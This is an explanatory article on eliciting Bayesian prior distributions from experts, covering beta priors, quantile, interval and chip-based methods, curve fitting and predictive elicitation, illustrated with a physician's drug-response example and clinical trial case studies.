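# Eliciting prior distributions from experts: quantile methods and natural-language statements

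## What is a prior distribution, and why ask an expert for one?

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst states a belief about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, called the prior distribution or prior, and revises it when data arrive. Prior elicitation is a structured procedure for getting an expert's knowledge about the quantity and expressing it as a prior. In some fields, analysts have little besides expert knowledge to start from. The 2006 textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, by O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, gives the safety of nuclear installations and the risk of terrorist attacks as examples.

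In their review *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) trace research on eliciting priors back to Robert Winkler's work of 1967. They judge that only a tiny fraction of people who build statistical models use the resulting tools. The established method is to ask the expert for numbers and fit a distribution to them. Since about 2024, researchers have also tried having the expert describe what she knows in ordinary sentences, which a language model converts into a distribution.

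### A physician's belief as a distribution

Suppose a physician expects about 30% of patients to respond to a new drug. The unknown quantity, θ (theta), is the share of all such patients who would respond. The single number 0.30 doesn't show how sure she is. She might be unsurprised by 0.20 or 0.40 but very surprised by 0.70. A distribution captures this by spreading probability over all values from 0 to 1.

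Statisticians usually choose the beta distribution as the prior for a share. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b). Suppose Beta(6,14) matches the physician's belief. Its mean is then 6/20, or 0.30.

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The 50% quantile, or median, of Beta(6,14) is about 0.29, so the physician thinks the true response rate is equally likely to be above or below 0.29. The 25% and 75% quantiles are about 0.23 and 0.37, and these two values and the median are called the quartiles. A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability. Here the 90% credible interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.48, with 5% of the probability below it and 5% above.

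The two settings, a and b, can also be read as patient counts. Beta(6,14) is the belief of someone who has, in effect, already seen 6 of 20 patients respond to the drug. Statisticians call the total, a+b, the effective sample size of the prior. A more confident physician might hold Beta(60,140), which has the same mean of 0.30 but an effective sample size of 200. Two experts can therefore agree on the best guess and still have very different priors.

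### From prior to posterior

Now 20 patients take the drug in a trial, and 12 respond. The likelihood is the probability of getting this result for each possible response rate θ. The probability of exactly 12 responses in 20 patients is about 18% if the true rate is 0.60 and about 0.4% if it is 0.30. The result therefore favours 0.60 over 0.30 by a factor of nearly 50.

Bayes' rule combines this with the prior. With y for the data,

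$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

On the right, p(θ) is the prior and p(y|θ) is the likelihood. The denominator, p(y), is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The left side is the posterior distribution, the belief after seeing the data. The physician's prior is proportional to θ^5 × (1−θ)^13, and the likelihood of 12 responses and 8 failures is proportional to θ^12 × (1−θ)^8. Their product is θ^17 × (1−θ)^21, which has the shape of Beta(18,22). In practice, one adds the 12 responses to a and the 8 failures to b.

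The posterior mean is 18/40, or 0.45, and the 90% credible interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.58. The mean is halfway between her expectation of 0.30 and the 0.60 seen in the trial because her prior counts as much as data from 20 patients, the number in the trial.

A colleague who professes no opinion might start from Beta(1,1), a flat line that treats every response rate as equally likely. The same trial takes this colleague to Beta(13,9), with a mean of 0.59 and a 90% interval from about 0.42 to 0.76. (The mean is not quite 0.60 because even the flat prior weighs two patients, one who responded and one who did not.)

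Which of them a hospital should believe depends on whether the physician's knowledge really is as informative as data from 20 patients, and the calculation can't settle that. Her prior gave only about a 3.5% chance to 12 or more responses in 20. Either the high response rate was luck or she was wrong about the drug, and the calculation gives 0.45 in both cases. Statisticians call it prior-data conflict when the observed data are notably inconsistent with the prior. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, asks companies to simulate such conflicts before a trial starts and see how much the results would suffer.

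### When the prior matters

The two colleagues disagree less as the number of patients grows. In every row of the table, 60% of the patients respond, and only the size of the trial changes.

| Responses / patients | Posterior mean, physician's prior Beta(6,14) | Posterior mean, flat prior Beta(1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 / 5 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 12 / 20 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 120 / 200 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
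| 1,200 / 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With data from only five patients, the physician's prior has four fifths of the weight in the estimate, but with 2,000 patients there is no need to interview her about this quantity.

Trials for rare diseases can be very small. Childhood polyarteritis nodosa, a severe inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, calculated that a conventional trial comparing two treatments for it would need 513 patients per group and take well over 30 years to recruit them. The planners thought 40 patients in all were feasible. So they brought 15 specialists to a two-day meeting and elicited a prior for the share of children who go into remission within six months on the standard drug, cyclophosphamide. The specialists agreed on Beta(3.6, 2.1), which carries about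 as much information as results from five patients. Adding results from a related trial raised that to 17 patients and put the most likely remission rate at 74%, against 71% for the newer and less toxic drug, mycophenolate mofetil.

The trial enrolled 11 children. Four of the five on cyclophosphamide went into remission, as did four of the six on mycophenolate. The trial's report, *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa*, gives posterior estimates of the remission rates of 75% and 71%, respectively. The 90% credible interval for cyclophosphamide was 51% to 86% before the trial and 57% to 86% after it, so most of the information in the final result came from the prior.

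That is a success for the method, but also a reason for care. When planning the trial, Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014, *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*) calculated how often a 40-patient version would wrongly endorse the newer drug. If the remission rate were 60% on the newer drug and 70% on the old one, their decision rule would declare the newer drug acceptable 29% of the time; the conventional limit for such errors is 2.5%. The cause was the prior, which already gave a 77% probability that the newer drug was good enough, and data from 40 patients could do little to change that. Hampson and colleagues call the approach a last resort for cases where an adequate conventional trial is not feasible.

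### Past studies and deliberately vague priors

A prior can come from earlier studies of the same quantity as well as from an expert. For example, the makers of Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent gut infection that the FDA approved in 2022, used the results of their mid-stage trial in the analysis of the final one. But earlier data may not be fully relevant, because adults may respond differently from children, or last decade's patients from this year's. The FDA warns that adult results given full weight would often outweigh the results of a children's trial, whatever those were. The analyst therefore has to discount the old data, and somebody must decide by how much.

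Experts often help decide how much weight such data should get. The polyarteritis specialists could use a trial of the same two drugs in 140 patients, nearly all adults, with a related disease. Before seeing its results, they stated how similar they expected remission rates to be in the two patient populations. Given that judgment, the 70 patients who had taken cyclophosphamide added only as much weight to the prior as 12 patients. The FDA also suggests formal elicitation as one way to decide how much to borrow from other data.

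The other alternative is to choose a prior that contains as little information as possible, such as the flat Beta(1,1), so that hopes for a new drug cannot bias the result. *Evaluation of a multi-arm multi-stage Bayesian design*, on trials that choose between several cancer treatments, gives this as one reason for using such a prior, and adds that readers with their own priors can then make use of the findings. With plenty of data, choosing such a prior barely affects the result.

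When data are scarce, a vague prior is a stronger assumption than it looks. The flat prior gives a 50% probability that the new drug works in more than half of all patients, while the physician gives about 3%. If she has good grounds for her doubt, using the flat prior ignores them and is implausibly optimistic. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules*, warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. Mikkola and colleagues advise against the practically flat priors that some analysts still use out of habit.

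The case for asking an expert is strongest where data are scarce, past studies are missing or only partly relevant, and someone still has relevant knowledge. Perianal fistulas in Crohn's disease, a painful complication of a chronic bowel disorder, are one example, since only one adequately sized trial submitted for a drug's approval has studied them. In *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, Noor, Zheng and colleagues (2026) elicited priors from a group of 11 gastroenterologists for seven drug options and a placebo. For remission after one year on placebo, the group agreed on a mean of 0.22 and a 90% credible interval from 0.05 to 0.46. For intravenous infliximab, the drug they knew best, the mean was 0.58, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.96. A prior that wide rules out very little, so conclusions about the drug would depend almost entirely on the next trial's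 data.

### Calibration

All of this assumes that the expert is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities an expert gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. For example, the physician is well calibrated if she gives 90% credible intervals for the response rates of 100 different drugs and about 90 of the intervals contain the true rate. One interval isn't enough to judge her calibration, because a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals still miss about 10% of the time.

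Poor calibration distorts the posterior. Suppose the physician's experience justified a weight of only ten patients, so that the right prior was Beta(3,7). Her posterior mean after the trial would then have been 0.50 instead of 0.45. Experts usually err in this direction, toward overconfidence. Anthony O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) mentions studies in which 95% intervals contained the truth perhaps as little as 65% of the time.

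### The expert and the facilitator

An elicitation normally involves an expert, who knows the subject but need not know any statistics, and a facilitator, who knows the process. The facilitator explains what the questions mean, asks them, turns the answers into a distribution, and shows it to the expert so that she can correct it. Software can do part or all of the facilitator's job, and a scientist who writes down a prior for her own analysis plays both roles. O'Hagan advises such a scientist to be as careful with herself as a facilitator would be with a stranger.

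Four statisticians acted as facilitators for the 15 clinicians at the polyarteritis meeting. The clinicians first heard talks on the disease, the evidence for its treatments and Bayesian reasoning. They then practised with a glass jar of 60 small wooden blocks, some pink and some black. They glimpsed the jar, stated a belief about the share of pink blocks, and watched the distribution on the screen change as volunteers drew samples of five. They gave their beliefs about the drugs only after this practice, each first alone with a questionnaire and then in conversation with a statistician.

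The most useful thing the facilitators could show the clinicians was how many patients' worth of data their opinions were equivalent to. The clinicians understood this readily, and when they saw the number for their opinion about the difference between the two drugs, they decided they had been too sure and lowered it. Hampson and colleagues report that some also changed their answers after the group discussion because they had misunderstood the questions.

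## How do quantile and interval methods turn judgments into a distribution?

Physicians don't usually think in terms of distributions such as Beta(6,14), so the facilitator asks them two basic kinds of questions that they can answer. The facilitator can fix a probability and ask for a value, such as the response rate that the drug is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Or the facilitator can fix a value and ask for a probability, such as the chance that the rate is above 0.40. Either way, each answer gives a point on the expert's cumulative distribution, the curve that shows, for every value, the probability that the quantity is at or below it. The facilitator then fits a full distribution to a few such points.

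Quantile and interval methods don't ask experts for a mean and a standard deviation, although that would be quicker, because nobody observes a standard deviation and experts are not good at stating one. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials, cites evidence that experts state standard deviations poorly.

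### Defining the quantity and its range

A session starts by precisely defining the unknown quantity, which is harder than it sounds. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes more than 30 elicitations at the drug company GSK in 2015 and 2016. The experts often confused a drug's true effect with the result of the next trial, which also varies by chance, so the facilitators now describe the true effect as the result of an infinitely large trial. In one session, the experts' beliefs about patients on standard care fell into three groups. Two experts had pictured patients who were new to treatment, and two others, patients for whom treatment had already failed. Once the facilitator clarified which patients the trial was for, the group could agree on one distribution.

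The next step is to set a plausible range. Many facilitators follow SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of templates, slides and software by Oakley and O'Hagan. As O'Hagan explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that she would be very surprised if the true value lay outside them. The facilitator then asks her to imagine a report that the true value is just beyond one of the bounds. She keeps the bound if she would assume the report was wrong, and moves it outward if she could believe it. The physician, for example, might settle on 0.05 and 0.70.

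This step is meant to make the expert consider extremes before she commits to a best guess, which helps against overconfidence. The bounds carry no stated probability because people may give much the same bound whatever probability they are asked for. O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses for an upper bound on the time of a drive to Heathrow airport. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he had asked for a bound they were 95% sure of or one they were almost sure of. SHELF therefore leaves the bounds out of the fitting, except as end points for distributions that need them.

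### Asking for values: the quartile method

The facilitator now asks for the median, perhaps with the question "At what response rate would you be equally happy to bet that the truth is higher or lower?" The physician says 0.29. The facilitator then says, "Suppose you learned that the rate was below 0.29. Where would you split that lower range so that both parts were equally likely?" The physician says 0.23, and she answers 0.37 to the same question about the upper range. Statisticians also call this the bisection method because each question cuts a range into two equally likely parts.

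The answers imply that the truth is equally likely to lie below 0.23, between 0.23 and 0.29, between 0.29 and 0.37, or above 0.37. The facilitator reads these four ranges back. If the physician would rather bet on one than another, she hasn't found her quartiles, so she moves a boundary.

In the quartile method, the expert never has to state a probability as a number, and every number in the conversation is her own. Using her own numbers matters because people adjust too little from a number somebody else has mentioned, an error psychologists call anchoring. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 course participants for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and for the probability that they had more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. The expert's only anchors are her own lower and upper bounds,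 and O'Hagan expects their effects to roughly cancel out.

In one variant, experts give tertiles, the two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) reports that some experiments found less overconfidence with tertiles than with bisection.

### Asking for probabilities: the fixed-interval method

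In this method, the facilitator names the values and the expert supplies the probabilities. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug that may cause blood clots. The facilitator could ask how probable it is that the share of patients with clots is 0.3 or less. The answers to two or three such questions, each with a different value, outline the expert's cumulative distribution.

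The facilitator has to choose which values to ask about, and a poor choice wastes questions on regions where the expert puts almost no probability. One SHELF version computes the values from the expert's own bounds and median. The lower value is two thirds of the way from the lower bound to the median, and the upper value is two thirds of the way from the upper bound to the median. For the physician, these are 0.21 and 0.43. If her belief is Beta(6,14), she should give a probability of about 20% to a rate below 0.21 and about 10% to a rate above 0.43.

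An expert who dislikes stating probabilities can instead compare the event with a spin of a wheel that has a grey sector. The facilitator asks whether she would rather win a prize if the response rate is below 0.21 or if the wheel stops on grey, and changes the size of the sector until she has no preference. If grey then covers a fifth of the wheel, her probability that the response rate is below 0.21 is 20%.

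Experts seem to manage this kind of question without much help. Dong and colleagues used a fixed-interval method to ask eight steel specialists how iron and steel flow through the US economy. They had worried that the interviews would take more than an hour and cause a lot of confusion, but most took under 30 minutes, and each expert asked for clarification about once. One specialist wasn't sure whether to describe uncertainty about the annual figure or its variation from month to month, a confusion similar to the one at GSK. Another gave upper limits for the shares of a material going to each destination that summed to less than 100%, so either the expert had made a mistake or the model lacked a destination.

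### Chips in bins: the histogram and roulette methods

The histogram method extends the fixed-interval questions to the whole range. The facilitator divides the range between the expert's lowest and highest values into equal-width bins, and the expert assigns a probability to each. In 1987 Gore proposed a version that uses gambling chips and is therefore called roulette. With 20 chips, each chip represents a probability of 5%, and the expert puts more chips in the bins she thinks are more likely.

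The physician's board might look like this:

| Response rate | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | Above 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability stated | 0% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Probability under Beta(6,14) | 1% | 15% | 36% | 31% | 13% | 3% | 0.3% |

The board shows the shape of the expert's distribution as she builds it, and she can revise it by moving a chip. *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs*, a study of foot rot treatment in sheep, used 20 five-pence coins with adhesive putty, so that the vets could stick them to a laminated sheet and move them. The European Food Safety Authority's experts distributed 20 chips in the same way for *Dietary reference values for sodium*.

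The best-known test of the method, by Johnson and colleagues (2010), involved 12 specialists who treat pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* describes how each specialist estimated the share of patients who would survive three years, marked the lowest and highest values that share could take, and then placed 20 stickers in the bins. They did this for patients with and without the blood thinner warfarin. The median time was 10 minutes. Eleven of the 12 found the response format easy to use, and 10 found the questions clear. When the specialists repeated the task, their answers agreed closely with the earlier ones, with a reliability coefficient of 0.93 out of a possible 1. Each specialist's answers were only moderately consistent with one another. Johnson and colleagues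 tested whether the method records beliefs stably, but did not compare those beliefs with how many patients survived.

Roulette has weaknesses that an expert wouldn't notice. With 20 chips, an expert can't state a probability between 0 and 5%, so she can't express how unlikely a rare outcome is. The facilitator also chooses the number and position of the bins, and people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan asked a class how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. When the lowest category was "less than 60", it received an average probability of 0.077. When he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two together received 0.104. The class was small, but an older experiment on reasons why a car won't start found the same kind of effect. O'Hagan also notes that experts are tempted to arrange their chips into a nice shape. The SHELF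 guidance therefore recommends quartiles or tertiles over roulette.

### Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence

A facilitator who has only a few minutes or a written questionnaire can use the four-step interval question. The expert gives the lowest value the quantity could realistically take, the highest value, a best guess, and finally her confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. Because she picks the interval before giving its probability, she doesn't have to find the ends of a 90% interval.

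Suppose the physician gives a low value of 0.15, a high value of 0.50, a best guess of 0.30, and 90% confidence that the interval contains the true value. The analyst usually treats 0.15 as the 5% quantile, 0.50 as the 95% quantile and 0.30 as the median. The fitted prior is close to Beta(6,14) and carries about as much information as 18 patients. If she changed only her last answer, to 70%, the same low and high values would become the 15% and 85% quantiles, and the prior would carry as much information as roughly 7 patients.

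The conversion also assumes that the remaining 10% is split equally between the two sides and that her "best guess" is the median. She said neither, and she could just as easily have meant the most likely value, which differs from the median when a belief is lopsided.

*A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* describes a related hybrid method in which the expert gives the lowest, most likely and highest values, and software divides the range on each side of the most likely value into equal intervals. For example, if the expert gives 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, four intervals would be 0.05–0.175, 0.175–0.30, 0.30–0.50 and 0.50–0.70. The expert then gives a probability for each interval instead of a single confidence figure.

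### Fitting the curve

Suppose the facilitator has the physician's quartiles and has decided on a beta distribution. It has only two parameters, and she gave three numbers, so in general no beta distribution matches all of them. The software looks for the closest one. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for her values 0.23, 0.29 and 0.37, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 that belong to them. Let F(x) be the probability that Beta(a,b) gives to values up to x. The software chooses a and b to make this sum as small as possible:

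$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \left( F(x_i) - p_i \right)^2$$

The table compares two candidates, both with a mean of 0.30.

| | Up to 0.23 | Up to 0.29 | Up to 0.37 | Sum of squared gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician's answers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |
| Beta(3,7) | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.0106 |
| Beta(6,14) | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.0004 |

Beta(3,7) is too spread out. The best fit is very close to a = 6 and b = 14, and the remaining gaps are no larger than the rounding in her answers. The same procedure works for chips or interval probabilities, because their running totals give points on the same cumulative curve. The physician's board, for example, puts 15% below 0.2, 50% below 0.3 and 80% below 0.4.

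Eliciting three judgments is better than eliciting two, even for a distribution with two parameters, because the third provides a check on the other two. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations (2020)* compared beta distributions fitted to three quantiles with beta distributions fitted to only the most likely value and the 95% quantile. Eliciting only two values would save time in the session, but it produced wider distributions.

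The facilitator then shows the physician the 90% credible interval of Beta(6,14), 0.15 to 0.48, which she did not state herself, and asks whether she agrees. If she thinks a rate above 0.48 has a one-in-ten chance instead of one in twenty, either her upper quartile or the shape of the curve is wrong, and they go back to revise it. In an example from the guide to the SHELF software, two experts agree on quartiles of 25%, 30% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote. The fitted beta distribution gives a 5% chance of a share below 15.2% and a 28.3% chance of a share below 25%. The experts had put that second chance at 25%, and the guide treats the fit as good enough.

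### Same quartiles, different tails

The software can fit many families besides the beta, and several may match the same answers. SHELF tries up to half a dozen, depending on the bounds it receives, and reports the sum of squared gaps for each. Two of them are the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and the log Student-t distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve with heavier tails. Both can be fitted to the physician's quartiles:

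| Family | Quartiles | 90% credible interval | Chance that the rate is above 0.60 | Posterior mean after 12 responses in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(6,14) | 0.23, 0.29, 0.37 | 0.15–0.48 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| Log-normal | 0.23, 0.29, 0.37 | 0.16–0.52 | 2% | 0.48 |
| Log Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) | 0.23, 0.29, 0.37 | 0.14–0.60 | 5% | 0.50 |

Her three answers aren't enough to distinguish these curves. The log-normal fits the quartiles slightly better than the beta does, but only because they were rounded, so picking the best fit would mean picking the log-normal because of a rounding error. The log Student-t assigns a probability of about 1.4% to response rates above 100%, so it needs an upper limit here.

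The difference is small in the middle and large in the tails. *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity (2017)*, which fits whichever of the gamma and log-normal is closer to an expert's chips, says the choice will rarely make much difference in practice. That is reasonable when the data fall near what the expert expected. But the trial in the table gave a response rate of 0.60, far from what the physician expected, so the thickness of her prior's upper tail determines how far the posterior moves toward the data.

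When several distributions fit an expert's quartiles, the facilitator can ask for another quantile. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions (2008)* considers an expert whose quartiles fit a normal distribution, a Student-t distribution and the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution equally well. If the quartiles are −0.67 and 0.67, the 90% quantile is 1.28 for the normal and about 2.08 for the Cauchy, so an expert who can state that quantile rules out at least one of them. But people find tail values harder to judge than central ones, which is why the facilitator asked for quartiles first. Choosing a particular curve doesn't solve this problem, because the quartiles alone don't determine the tail.

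Experts can also have real knowledge about the tails. Dallow and colleagues describe a hay fever treatment that combined two drugs. Six experts gave a prior for its advantage over one of the drugs alone, and statisticians built a second prior from earlier trials. The statistical prior was much wider. It included the possibility that the combination was worse than that drug alone, which made no scientific sense, and benefits larger than the clinicians thought possible. The next study had a 55% chance of success under the expert prior and 80% under the statistical prior. Dallow and colleagues considered the 80% too optimistic, and the team decided to run its two large trials in sequence instead of in parallel.

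### Distributions built from the quantiles themselves

Some statisticians would rather not choose a family and then accept an imperfect fit. A quantile-parameterised distribution takes the expert's quantiles as its parameters, so that the curve passes exactly through them. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review the main types. Instead of a formula for the probability of each value, such a distribution usually starts from a formula for the value at each probability u. In its three-term form, the metalog distribution is

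$$Q(u) = a_1 + a_2 \ln\frac{u}{1-u} + a_3 \left(u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

Substituting the physician's three answers gives three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved exactly without searching for a best fit. At u = 0.50 the logarithm is zero, so a₁ is the median, 0.29. The equations for the lower and upper quartiles then give a₂ = 0.064 and a₃ = 0.036. The coefficient a₂ sets the spread, and a₃ makes the upper half wider than the lower half, as she described. The resulting 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.15 and 0.53.

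The metalog takes more terms as the number of answers grows, and 10 to 15 terms are enough for virtually any shape. This makes it useful when the answers must be reproduced exactly. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)*, a survey of forecasts, the original plan was to fit gamma distributions to three answers per person, but a gamma has only two parameters and couldn't reproduce all three, so metalogs were used instead. For some respondents whose metalog failed its checks, the analysis included an attempt to fit a type of distribution that Hadlock and Bickel had built from the Johnson family.

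Such failures happen because not every set of coefficients gives a proper distribution. Q(u) has to rise as u rises, but with many terms it may fall somewhere, and the analyst then has to approximate some of the quantiles instead of matching them exactly. Treating exact agreement as accuracy is also risky. If the expert was careless about one quartile, the curve reproduces the error, whereas a poor fit with an ordinary two-parameter family might have prompted the analyst to ask about it again.

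These distributions still leave a choice about tails. The metalog above gives a 2% chance to a response rate over 0.60, as the log-normal does. The distribution that Myerson proposed in 2005 passes through the same three quartiles, but its formula gives zero probability to any response rate below 0.05, a limit nobody asked the physician about. Perepolkin and colleagues show that variants of Myerson's distribution have heavier tails for the same three quantiles, and they suggest choosing among them by asking the expert for one more quantile further out. The same advice applies to ordinary families.

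### What experts do with the questions

GSK started with the quartile method. Dallow and colleagues found that some experts did not fully understand what a quartile was. The fitted distributions were also sometimes U-shaped, with the most probability at the two extremes, which did not match what the experts believed.

For example, the physician might take "lower quartile" to mean "low end" and give her plausible bounds, 0.05 and 0.70, as her quartiles, with a median of 0.29. The closest beta distribution then has a ≈ 0.4 and b ≈ 0.65. Because both parameters are below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1, so the most likely outcomes are that the drug helps almost nobody or almost everybody. Training reduced such errors at GSK but did not end them, and the company came to prefer roulette for individual experts. For a group's joint prior, it uses fixed-value questions, which ask for the probability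 that the quantity is below each of three values.

Even with roulette, many experts thought that their chips had to form a symmetrical bell, the shape they had seen throughout their statistical training, so facilitators now show lopsided examples first. A distribution with a single peak also can't describe the beliefs of an expert who thinks the drug may not work. Asked for one smooth distribution, such experts tend to push it toward good results to avoid implying harm. Dallow and colleagues therefore ask how likely the drug is to work at all, and then ask for a distribution of its effect if it does. In one session the group gave an 80% probability to some benefit, so the final prior put 80% of the weight on the distribution for a working drug and 20% on the response that the group expected under standard care.

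GSK's choice of chips and bins is the common one. Morgan and colleagues cite 16 publications that used this method and only two that elicited quantiles, although more than half of the 41 followed some version of SHELF, whose own guidance prefers quantiles. They acknowledge that each quantile has a clear definition and that the answers depend less on the facilitator's choice of range and bins. If the physician's quantiles produce a U-shaped curve, the mistake is obvious and she can correct it in a minute. If the facilitator's bins led her to spread her chips too evenly, the curve will look reasonable and the error will be harder to notice.

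Experiments that directly compare quantile and interval questions give mixed results. In 1974, Murphy and Winkler had four experienced weather forecasters in Denver predict temperatures. Two of them used bisection to state seven quantiles, and the other two gave probabilities for intervals of fixed width around a median. The bisection forecasts matched the observed frequencies much better. But with only two forecasters using each method, the result may reflect the forecasters more than the methods.

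Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found the opposite in a larger test. Their 72 students judged temperatures in Palo Alto, both by giving values for fixed probabilities and by giving probabilities for fixed values. When checked against 345 past temperatures, the fixed-value answers were slightly but consistently more accurate. They were also a little faster to give, and 50 of the students preferred this method. This is the better experiment, but the students had everyday experience of the local weather, so the result may not hold for a physician judging a drug that few patients have tried.

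In practice, *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reports that analysts in health economics have justified their choice of method by citing small pilot exercises, general research on methods, what earlier models had used, or the claim that a format is less of a burden for experts. Very few of the trial publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed explain how a curve was fitted to the experts' answers, and only one compared several families of distributions. When a family chosen in advance fitted badly, the analysts often seem to have kept it because it was mathematically convenient.

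## What can the expert be asked when the model's parameters mean nothing to her?

Quartile questions suit a response rate because the physician has watched patients respond or fail to respond. Many models also contain quantities that nobody has ever observed. Suppose the drug sometimes causes a serious side effect, and an analyst wants to model how the risk changes with age. The usual choice is logistic regression. With p for the risk at a given age, it assumes

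$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{age}$$

The left side is the log-odds. The intercept β₀ is the log-odds for a patient aged zero, and the slope β₁ is the change in log-odds per year of age. The physician can say about how many of her 70-year-old patients have the side effect, but she has no opinion about the log-odds for a newborn, who would never get the drug.

Mikkola and colleagues point out that many parameters, especially in the social sciences, have meaning only within their model, unlike a quantity such as the weight of a star. For such parameters, the facilitator can ask the expert about outcomes she could observe, and the analyst works out which prior on the parameters would imply her answers. Statisticians call this predictive elicitation.

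### Two risks fix two coefficients

Suppose the physician puts the risk at 10% for a 40-year-old and 30% for a 70-year-old. The log-odds are then −2.20 and −0.85. They rise by 1.35 over 30 years, so the slope is 0.045 per year, and going back 40 years from −2.20 gives an intercept of −4.0. The facilitator can check the result by calculating the risk at another age, such as 85, where the model gives 46%. If the physician finds that far too high, either one of her risks is wrong or the log-odds don't rise in a straight line with age.

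The physician is also unsure of both risks, so each needs a distribution. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, build on a method that Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson published in 1996. Suppose her beliefs are Beta(1,9) for the risk at 40 and Beta(3,7) for the risk at 70. If the two beliefs are independent, the resulting prior on the coefficients is equivalent to data from 20 imaginary patients: ten 40-year-olds, one of whom had the side effect, and ten 70-year-olds, three of whom did. The analyst adds these patients to the real ones and fits the regression to all of them.

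The intercept and slope in this prior have a correlation of −0.98, although the beliefs about the two risks were independent, because a steeper line has to start lower to pass near the same two points. An analyst who ignored the correlation and gave each coefficient its own normal prior with the right mean and spread would get a 90% interval for the risk at 70 of about 0.01% to 99.9%, compared with the physician's 10% to 55%. This is a good reason not to elicit coefficients one by one, even from an expert who understands them.

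Polson and Sokolov tried the method on a simulated trial of a skin disease drug with 300 patients, using the same two beta distributions for the response rates on placebo and on the top dose. The 95% intervals were only 3% to 6% narrower than with a flat prior, because the beta distributions added the equivalent of just 20 patients to the trial's 300. With either prior, the estimated response on placebo was above 15%, when the true rate was 10%. The model assumed a straight line, but the simulated response levelled off at higher doses, and a prior on the line's coefficients can't correct that mismatch.

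### The prior predictive distribution

The physician's answers were statements about data. The prior predictive distribution is the distribution of data that a model and its prior together expect before any data are seen. Write y for the data, θ for the parameters, and λ for the hyperparameters, the numbers that determine the prior's shape, such as a and b in a beta distribution. Then

$$p(y \mid \lambda) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \lambda)\, d\theta$$

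A computer can approximate the integral by repeatedly drawing parameter values from the prior and generating data from the model with those values. The 3.5% chance that the Beta(6,14) prior gave to 12 or more responses in 20 patients was a probability from the prior predictive distribution. In predictive elicitation, the expert states some features of this distribution, and the analyst searches for the λ that reproduces them.

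In 1980, Kadane, Dickey and colleagues used questions about the outcome to elicit priors for ordinary linear regression, where the outcome is a measurement such as the yield of a chemical process. *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) describes the questions. At each of several settings of the predictors, the expert gives the median of the outcome and then, by repeated bisection, the 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% quantiles. The medians determine the best guesses for the coefficients, and the higher quantiles determine how heavy the tails are.

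That method works for one type of model. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, set out a procedure for any model that can generate data:

1. The analyst chooses the model and a family of priors.
2. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into ranges, and the expert gives a probability for each, for as many kinds of case as she likes. She can use quantiles or chips.
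3. A search algorithm looks for the λ whose predictive probabilities are closest to hers. It treats her numbers as noisy readings of her belief, so it doesn't have to match them exactly.
4. The analyst checks the remaining mismatch. A large one means that no prior in the family, combined with this model, can express what she said.

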